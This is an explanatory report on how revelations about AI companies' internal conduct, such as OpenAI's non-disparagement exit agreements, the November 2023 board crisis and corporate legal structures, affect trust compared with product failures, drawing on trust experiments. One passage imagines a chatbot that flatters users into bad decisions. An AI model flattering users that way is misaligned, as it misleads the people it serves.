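# How revelations about internal conduct shift trust in frontier AI developers

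## Why trust in an AI developer depends on what happens inside it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies publish many statements about safety, such as that they tested a model before release, would hold back one that proved too dangerous, or dedicate some share of their computing power to safety research. Outsiders can check few of these statements. Since 2023, however, board disputes, leaked contracts, resignations, court testimony and dismissals have shown how some of the companies behave in private, and people have had to decide whether to believe the companies less or more as a result.

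If a company's chatbot gives a user the wrong deadline for a tax return, the error is evidence about one model and one kind of question, and the user can look the date up. Learning that the company's exit agreements forbid former employees to criticise it, as OpenAI's did until 2024, makes their silence less reassuring, though it is no evidence about the chatbot's tax answers. An outsider who trusted the company partly because no former employee was complaining can no longer rely on that silence, and has less reason to believe any safety statement that rested on it.

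### Trust and its three grounds

The standard account of trust in this field comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting it to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The last condition matters most here, because someone who could inspect everything a developer does would have little need to trust it.

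Mayer and colleagues traced trust to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so one may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm that consistently puts profit above everything else is keeping to a principle, but it lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle. People judge integrity from the consistency of past actions, reports from credible third parties, and whether words and actions match.

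A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. The 1995 article gives the example of a mentor who is highly able and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who may therefore hesitate to confess a mistake. Doubt about any one of the three can undermine trust. Daily use of a chatbot gives a person plenty of evidence about the developer's ability but very little about whether the company means well or keeps its word.

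Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about the other party from observation and third parties but has had too few dealings to judge its benevolence. Most members of the public arguably never get past that stage with an AI company, because they deal with the chatbot and not with the people who decide when to release it. If the proposition applies to them, news about a company's conduct should strongly affect their trust. But Mayer and colleagues did not present it as a finding, and their model concerns two specific parties in an organisation. They also criticised research that shifted between levels of analysis, as applying their model to millions of people and a corporation does. Experiments on broken trust are a better guide to how much each ground for trust matters.

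Trust is also different from trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the other party. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on the attitude because pollsters can measure it easily. She cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but these figures don't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Finding out who deserves trust is harder, and O'Neill thought the difficulty was deep because the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness. Outsiders therefore need indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, about specific claims and commitments more than about whole professions or industries.

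Safety credibility is a narrower form of trustworthiness. It is how much a developer's statements about safety deserve to be believed, given its record and what others can check. Safety credibility and public trust in the company can each fall without the other.

### Process revelations and product failures

A process revelation is new public information about how a company makes decisions, whether it keeps its promises, or how it treats its staff. A product failure is a fault in what the product does or a harm it causes, whether or not anyone knows what decisions led to it. The exit papers are a process revelation, and the wrong tax deadline is a product failure.

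Many real cases combine a product failure with a revelation about the developer's internal process. A chatbot that flatters users into bad decisions is a product failure. If a memo then shows that managers saw the warning signs and shipped the model anyway, the case is also a process revelation, and nobody can cleanly separate the anger about the flattery from the anger about the memo. Such cases are poor evidence for separating the two effects, even when they get a lot of attention.

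There is a philosophical reason to expect people to react differently to a wrong answer from an AI model than to a developer's broken promise about safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. On this view, a wrong answer is closer to the broken clock, and a broken promise about safety is closer to betrayal. But Baier's account rests on an expectation of goodwill, and critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any. Other philosophers treat trust as no more than a low estimate of the risk in relying on someone. For them, the wrong answer and the broken promise are both evidence about risk, and whichever changes the estimate more matters more.

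Some would go further and base trust on outcomes instead of internal process. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) separates responsible AI, which it calls a matter of internal process, from trustworthy AI, which depends on independently verified real-world outcomes. It compares AI to cars, where good engineering practice in the factory is welcome but buyers rely on tests, certificates and the record on the road. The argument is persuasive for harms that turn up often and soon. It is weaker for the harms that developers say worry them most, which are rare, very large, or likely to begin inside the company before any customer uses the model. Those harms have no comparable track record, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of its own precautions, and on the conduct that makes that account more or less believable.

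Reddit users who discuss trust in generative AI mostly talk about whether it works. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) used crowdworkers and language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31% of the posts expressed trust and 26% distrust. Competence came up in 70,851 of the trusting posts, and integrity in only 8,480. Unreliability was the most common theme in the distrusting posts, appearing in 56,257, compared with 17,631 for dishonesty. Personal experience was by far the most common reason given for either attitude.

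This is the best early evidence against the idea that process matters more, with two qualifications. First, the classifiers were bad at detecting integrity. None in the main results scored above 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while several scored above 0.95 on competence. The human annotators seldom agreed about integrity either. Second, the study was about trust in the technology, on forums where people discuss using it. Even there, posts voicing distrust mentioned the companies responsible more often than posts voicing trust did.

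Survey research has the same ambiguity about what people are trusting. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel? (2026)* measured the three grounds with statements such as "This AI assistant is honest" and "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China (2026)* likewise treats benevolence and integrity as qualities that a system appears to have. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to this approach in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They argue that people trust the institutions, professionals and accountability arrangements around a system, and that locating trust in the system itself can obscure who is responsible. A respondent who rates a chatbot as honest may have no view of the firm that made it, so that rating should not stand in for trust in the developer.

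### What outsiders cannot check

Users can sometimes judge an AI's answer, but they cannot tell whether the company ran a test it described, left out an awkward result, or gave its safety team the resources it had promised. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, developers keep private much of what they know about problems that came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or the security of the model, but it still leaves policymakers short of evidence.

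Readers of published test results still have to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets a reader establish the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has. The few who get more usually do so under private contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings.

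Most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what the developers chose or were required to disclose, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* notes in discussing whistleblowers. Revelations about internal conduct are valuable because they are the exception, but they are an unrepresentative sample because they come from lawsuits, leaks and people with grievances. A company with no scandals may have quieter staff or stricter contracts rather than better conduct.

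Secrecy hurts careful companies as well. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount them all. A developer that spends heavily on safety gets no more credit than one that copies its language. Disclosure alone does little to solve this, because a firm that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, a risk it could avoid by keeping quiet.

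### Three audiences

The public sees products, prices and news. People's poll answers and their use of products both reflect trust, but the two can conflict. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Many of these people presumably use chatbots anyway. According to Mayer and colleagues, people can cooperate without trust when they have no good alternative, when little is at stake for them, or when they expect someone else to punish misconduct. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people trust a developer. If they leave right after a revelation, when the product itself has not changed, that is better evidence that they have lost trust.

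Employees see far more than outsiders, though not everything. Their trust shows in whether they stay, leave or speak out, but these choices also have other causes. An employee may stay for the salary or for vested equity (a share in the company's value already earned), and may leave for a better offer. Silence doesn't necessarily show trust either. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger"; staff can predict this reaction perfectly, so they don't bring bad news. Employees' actions also inform outsiders, who rely on staff as credible third parties to learn about a company's integrity.

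Lawmakers and regulators, unlike the public, can demand documents and testimony, but they have to know what to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation (2026)* explains that regulators cannot independently establish which models a company uses only in-house, and that a power to request records is of little use if they do not know the law covers the developer. The state laws on frontier developers in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) call for quarterly confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use. Regulators still depend on the company's own account, or on an insider who recognises a problem, understands its legal significance and is willing to risk their career. Lawmakers show how far they trust developers through letters, hearings and statutes. A law that makes companies disclose information or protects staff who speak out is a fair sign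 that its drafters no longer want to rely on assurances, though party politics and lobbying also shape statutes.

### The companies and their legal forms

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The Foundation owns 26% of the equity, but its power comes from a special class of share that would let it control the board even if it sold that stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Its OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public (Wheatley, 2026,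 *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude and is a public benefit corporation. On the eve of its stock market debut in November 2026, it was set to become the most valuable such company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Before the listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot read the terms on which shareholders might dissolve the trust. The company's listing documents proposed giving its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would keep electing most of the board, according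 to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

Google, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, is also listed, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its shareholder votes. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023 and merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.

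A developer's legal form is a kind of safety claim and deserves the same scrutiny as its other claims. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the purpose of a public benefit charter. Directors of an ordinary company who thought Musk the wrong owner would still have breached their duties by refusing so high a price, and a public benefit charter is meant to leave them room to refuse. Experts also told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the phrase did not bind the company to anything. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. That is a good test of a developer's other promises too, because even an insincere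 company would keep a promise that requires no sacrifice.

### What would settle the question

The central question is whether revelations about internal conduct have changed trust in these companies more than the quality or failures of their products have. To show this for the public, confidence would have to drop, or many users leave, soon after a revelation and at a time when the product had not got worse. The drop would also have to be larger at the company concerned than at its rivals, because a similar fall at all of them could just as well reflect worsening opinion of AI in general. If polls stayed flat through the scandals but moved with new models, prices or harms to users, that would suggest that the revelations have not had the larger effect.

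Employees and lawmakers require different tests. Employees who leave can give their reasons, which carry more weight when leaving costs them money or when several people independently give the same account. Lawmakers' concerns can be inferred from the rules they choose. Rules on whistleblowers and disclosure respond to a developer's conduct, while rules on what a chatbot may tell a child respond to the product. The answer may differ among the three audiences.

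Polls cannot determine whether a revelation should lower a developer's safety credibility. A revelation may be strong evidence that a company's safety statements are unreliable even if the public barely noticed it, or it may have no bearing on them even if it filled the news for a week.

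## What experiments say about broken trust

Research on lost trust began long before the disputes at AI companies, and most of it concerns nuclear plants, food and individual employees. Its best-known result is that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which Slovic (1993) called the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. In a study he reported, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about how a nuclear power plant was run and rated how strongly each would affect their trust. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Only one piece of good news had a substantial effect, which was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

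The students were predicting their own reactions, and it is hard to say what good news would match an accident in size. Still, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events had the greater impact. In the two surveys behind *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), reactions to news depended on whether it was good or bad and on how much people generally trusted the industry. A scandal may therefore affect a company's admirers and its critics differently.

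These studies compared bad news with good news, so they can't show whether a broken promise harms a company more than a faulty product does. Testing that requires comparing two kinds of bad news.

### Errors and dishonesty

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a filmed job interview and had them play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The recruiter in the film mentioned a report that the candidate had once filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she had supposedly not known the tax code well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. The faulty return was the same in both, so any difference in how participants rated her had to come from the explanation.

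In a pilot, 71 undergraduates rated the candidate just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply. On a seven-point scale, willingness to hire her fell 2.0 points (from 5.28 to 3.26) when she was accused of ignorance and 2.8 points (from 4.84 to 2.00) when she was accused of dishonesty. Willingness to take a risk on her, measured separately, fell about 1.5 points after either accusation. Kim and colleagues ran the pilot only to check that an unproven accusation would lower trust, and did not test whether one accusation lowered it more than the other.

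Each accusation also weakened the other belief. Students who heard that she didn't know the tax code also rated her integrity lower, down from 5.32 to 3.51. Kim and colleagues suspected this happened because the video stopped at the accusation, leaving viewers to wonder what else might come out.

### Why one lie can outweigh one mistake

The usual explanation comes from a 1979 model by the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer, which Kim and colleagues adopted. People assume that a skilled person sometimes fails but an unskilled person cannot perform brilliantly, so they treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. When judging honesty, they assume that dishonest people often behave honestly, because it benefits them or because someone is watching, but that honest people never cheat. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence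 of dishonesty and one honest act as weak evidence of honesty.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how a revelation should change trust. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks a firm is 70% likely to be honest, then learns that it has a hidden non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids former staff to criticise it. Suppose also that 5% of honest firms and 50% of dishonest ones have such a clause. Out of 1,000 firms, 700 are honest and 35 of those have the clause, while 300 are dishonest and 150 of those have it. Only 35 of the 185 firms with the clause are honest, so the outsider's belief that the firm is honest should fall from 70% to about 19%.

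Suppose the outsider also puts the chance that the firm is competent at 0.70, then sees a bug in its product. If 40% of competent firms and 70% of incompetent ones ship visible bugs, then by the same arithmetic, 490 of 1,000 firms have a bug and 280 of those are competent. The outsider's belief that the firm is competent falls only to about 0.57.

The example also reproduces Slovic's asymmetry. If the outsider looks for a hidden clause and finds none, their belief that the firm is honest rises only from 0.70 to 0.82, because half of dishonest firms would also have passed the check.

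The result depends entirely on the inputs, and some plausible changes would reverse it.

| What the outsider learns (invented numbers) | Chance if the firm is honest or competent | Chance if it is not | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden non-disparagement clause | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Visible bug | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Hidden clause, in an industry where most firms copy the same contract | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
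| Severe fault that competent firms almost never allow | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Hidden clause, at a firm people already think dishonest | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If honest firms commonly use such clauses, an outsider learns very little from finding one. A product fault can damage trust as much as a lie if competent firms hardly ever let that kind of fault through. Faults also add up, so four ordinary bugs with independent causes would lower belief in the firm's competence to about 0.20. People who already think a firm dishonest have little trust left to lose. The firm loses nine points with them over the clause, fewer than the thirteen it would lose over a bug with someone who had thought it competent.

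The two beliefs also matter for different decisions. Someone who learns of a hidden clause could reasonably keep using the same spreadsheet tool but begin to doubt the company's account of its safety tests.

### Apology, denial and silence

A company's response to an accusation changes what people conclude. In Kim and colleagues' first main study, 200 business students watched the candidate either apologise and promise it wouldn't happen again, or deny the accusation and blame office politics. When she was accused of ignorance, they rated her integrity at 5.32 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. When she was accused of dishonesty, the order reversed, with 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial. Willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, but less strongly. An apology combines an admission of guilt with a promise to improve. People more readily believe that someone can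 learn the tax code than that a cheat has become honest, so when the accusation is dishonesty, the admission lowers trust more than the promise restores it.

The second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling that found the candidate innocent or guilty. The results for guilty candidates are the most useful for judging companies because they show what happens once the evidence comes out.

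| Accusation, later upheld | Her response | Integrity rating | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

A candidate who falsely denied a mistake that reflected only on her skill ended up with the same integrity rating as one who had cheated, because the denial was itself dishonest. A developer runs the same risk if it insists its model is fine and internal messages later show that managers knew otherwise.

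The hiring column fits poorly with the idea that dishonesty always does more damage than ignorance. Once the ruling had established guilt, willingness to hire her depended on whether she had admitted the offence, and barely on whether it was ignorance or fraud. However, the ruling used the word "malfeasance" in both versions, which may have made the error sound like misconduct.

Kim and colleagues worried that their results imply that lying is rewarded. On most measures, including integrity, a candidate who falsely denied dishonesty scored almost as well as one who confessed immediately, though participants were much less willing to hire the candidate who had lied. Before any ruling, denial was the better strategy against an accusation of dishonesty. Public trust after a firm's denial is therefore a poor guide to whether the firm deserves it.

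Companies seem to face the same incentives. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally recommended apology as the best way to restore a company's image, but denial outperformed apology in their own study. In two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (*Silence Speaks Volumes*, 2007) found that declining to comment was a poor response to either kind of accusation. Like an apology, silence does not dispel the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it offers no promise to improve.

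### When values colour the facts

The examples so far have treated honesty and competence as separate beliefs. In *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, Earle and Siegrist (2008) describe their 2006 model, which links the two. It divides what people learn about an organisation into morality information (actions that reflect its values) and performance information (its record and the rules that constrain it). In this model, shared values produce trust and a good record produces confidence. Either can lead people to cooperate, but they interpret the record according to whether they think the organisation shares their values. Readers may take a developer's published test results as evidence if they think it shares their concern about dangerous AI, but as advertising if they doubt its motives.

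Two studies that fitted statistical models to people's answers supported the main links, though this is weaker support than an experiment would give. Siegrist (2021) warned in the review *Trust and Risk Perception* that most studies of trust and risk are surveys, which provide limited information about causes.

*Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reports six studies with 1,567 participants. People who learned that someone had behaved immorally judged that person less competent, even though people generally say morality and competence are independent. Two of the studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. If the effect extends to companies, news of a broken promise could make people think worse of a product that has not changed. It would then be hard to tell from a poll whether people had lost faith in the company's honesty or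 its skill.

In *When Does Competence Matter?*, Zheng et al. (2023) challenge the view that character normally outweighs competence, using four trust-game experiments in which one player decides how much to risk on another. They suggest that assurances built into the situation can stand in for good character, so people could give weight to a party's skill without being sure of its motives. This fits how strongly Slovic's students reacted to a local board that could close the plant. For AI developers, the obvious equivalent would be an outside body with real powers over them.

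In a 2008 experiment, Earle and Siegrist found that fair procedures do not always earn trust. They mailed questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland, describing decisions about environmental risks. The descriptions varied in whether the procedure was fair and whether the resulting policy tightened or loosened controls. When the issue was morally important to people, the policy affected their trust but the fairness of the procedure had no effect. Fairness had a moderate effect only when the issue was unimportant to them. Someone who thinks that nobody should be building more powerful AI may not care whether a company's board followed a proper procedure when it decided to build it. None of the questionnaires described an organisation deceiving anyone, so the experiment did not test how deception affects trust.

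### From students to companies

Kim and colleagues' participants were students who had, on average, at most a few years of full-time work experience. They judged one fictional stranger in a single session. The team expected the pattern to hold in longer relationships, but cited an earlier study in which denial worked better than admission after longer dealings. The experiments also did not test responses that are open to companies but not to a job candidate, such as dismissing executives or setting up an oversight committee.

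Replication is another concern. Fuoli et al. describe the findings on apology and denial as consistent, but the studies they cite come largely from the same group of researchers. The samples were also small, with about 50 people for each version of the interview in the first main study. Larger tests are possible. Schweinsberg et al. (2015) repeated an experiment on how people judge a company accused of misconduct, increasing the sample from 158 undergraduates to 3,820 people.

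Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal shows what can happen with a real company over several months. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook had known since 2015 and had not told those users. The service worked as well as before, so this was mostly a process revelation, although a product feature had exposed the data.

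The effect on stated trust was large. The Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, asked Facebook users whether the company was committed to protecting their personal information. In 2017, 79% agreed, but in April 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress, only 28% did. Yet Facebook reported that its daily users worldwide rose from 1.40 billion in December 2017 to 1.47 billion in June 2018. The number in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million, so growth abroad was not masking a decline there.

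Some Facebook users did cut back. In a Pew survey in May and June 2018, 42% of adult users in the United States said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the previous year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. Because the answers cover a whole year, some of the breaks may have started before the scandal.

The theory fits what people said about Facebook but poorly predicts what they did, probably because leaving Facebook meant leaving friends who were still on it. Chatbot users can switch to a rival without persuading anyone else to switch, so a scandal might reduce use of AI products more than it reduced use of Facebook. The Ponemon question was also specifically about privacy, and people may still have trusted Facebook to deliver their messages.

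### Experiments on trust in AI

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested the effect of reading about AI advances, not revelations about developers' conduct. In March and April 2024, 1,491 US adults each read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, including GPT-4 and the companion chatbot Replika, and half read about scientific work without AI, such as how babies learn language through rhythm. They then rated how much they trusted each advance.

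People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating, which compared chatbot romance with research on the brain chemistry of love. Texts paired like that differ in much more than whether AI was involved. More importantly for judging developers, the experiment did not vary what people knew about any company, its leaders or its conduct. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model, but participants read nothing about whether OpenAI had kept or broken a promise.

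Large surveys don't show how revelations affect trust in AI developers either. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of believing that AI is good for humanity. Their data concern AI in general, not the companies that make it, and cannot show what would change people's minds.

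None of these experiments directly compares how process and product failures affect trust in an AI company. Researchers would need to tell some people about a developer's misconduct and others about an equally severe fault in its model, then measure trust in the company rather than in AI. If they compared a secret contract with a trivial bug, or a minor broken promise with a fault that injured someone, the difference in severity would determine the result.

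## Founding promises and the OpenAI board crisis, 2015 to early 2024

OpenAI's staff knew Sam Altman well, unlike the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments, who judged a tax accountant they did not know. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 for not being candid with it, almost all of the staff demanded his return. The board existed because of promises OpenAI had made since 2015.

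### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. They and other donors, including Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written later to oppose a restructuring of the company, quotes Altman as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

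In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty", the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualified. It also loosened the 2015 promise of openness, since OpenAI now expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

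In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company because it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who put in $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap took effect. Some people already worried that OpenAI would become like any other AI start-up.

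The safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI's other promises depended heavily on the board, because it was the only body with both the power and the duty to enforce them.

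### Who believed the promises

The founders expected the nonprofit structure to help with hiring. They wrote in 2015 that they hoped the goal and structure would matter most to the best people in the field, and Fortune (2015) described the first team as a who's who of artificial intelligence. An early OpenAI mission page described 60 full-time researchers and engineers as dedicated to the mission regardless of opportunities for "selfish gain". The company formed in 2019 added equity like a start-up's, partly to attract staff. People who joined after that had both idealistic and financial reasons to do so, and their decision to join doesn't show which mattered more.

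Researchers elsewhere thought fairly well of OpenAI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They were asked how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, OpenAI averaged 1.50, the highest score of any company, followed by Microsoft at 1.43, Google at 1.35 and Facebook at 0.58. OpenAI's lead over Microsoft was within the margin of error, and scientific associations scored much higher, at 2.12. The survey took place six months after OpenAI's capped-profit change, so the change had not ruined its standing among researchers.

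The nonprofit form seems to have impressed the public less. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a June 2018 survey that used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, confidence in the nonprofit to develop AI averaged 1.44, the same as for "tech companies" in general and barely above Microsoft's 1.40. Few respondents can have known much about OpenAI at the time.

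### Two early departures

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 showed how strongly researchers could react to a company's treatment of one employee. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter of protest, and several members of Congress wrote to Google with questions. Zhang and colleagues note that over 3,000 Google employees had also signed a petition in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US military.

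Gebru's supporters could judge her detailed public account, and many of them could read a draft of the paper. Their signatures show that staff and researchers were angry, but not what users of Google's products thought.

The departures that led to Anthropic attracted much less attention. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. A group of senior people leaving together is usually stronger evidence of a problem than one resignation, but they said little publicly about their reasons, and OpenAI presented the parting as friendly. The most visible reaction came from investors, who put $124 million into the new company that May. Amodei was among the OpenAI staff who had compiled memos about alleged deceptions by Altman, but this became public only in 2026, through a New Yorker investigation summarised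 in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

### November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because the board had found him "not consistently candid" with it, which hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no example. A spokesperson did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked what the lack of candour concerned, according to The Washington Times (2023).

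The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no equity in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman was supposed to step down as board chair but stay on as OpenAI's president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three further departures, including the director of research's.

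By Sunday, investors were pushing for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

Staff began circulating a letter to the board the same day. It demanded that the current directors appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Otherwise the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 signatures at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times'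 *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees.

Sutskever also signed the letter, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors had still not commented publicly when The Guardian reported on the letter.

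The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Two days later, in Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), the Associated Press still called his removal "mostly unexplained". On 29 November, OpenAI confirmed a new initial board, with the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair, alongside the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

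Whether or not Altman had been candid, these events were a process revelation about the nonprofit's control. Directors with no financial stake had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission, and everyone with money in the company had agreed to accept the cost, but employees and investors got the decision reversed within five days. That gave outsiders who had counted on the board as a safeguard good reason to rely on it less. A defender of the structure could reply that these directors used their power badly, and that a board that had prepared its evidence and warned its partners might have prevailed.

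### The review and Toner's account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the earlier board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

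The summary criticises the earlier directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. But WilmerHale concluded that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding only weakly clears Altman, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. The summary does not say whether Altman had been candid.

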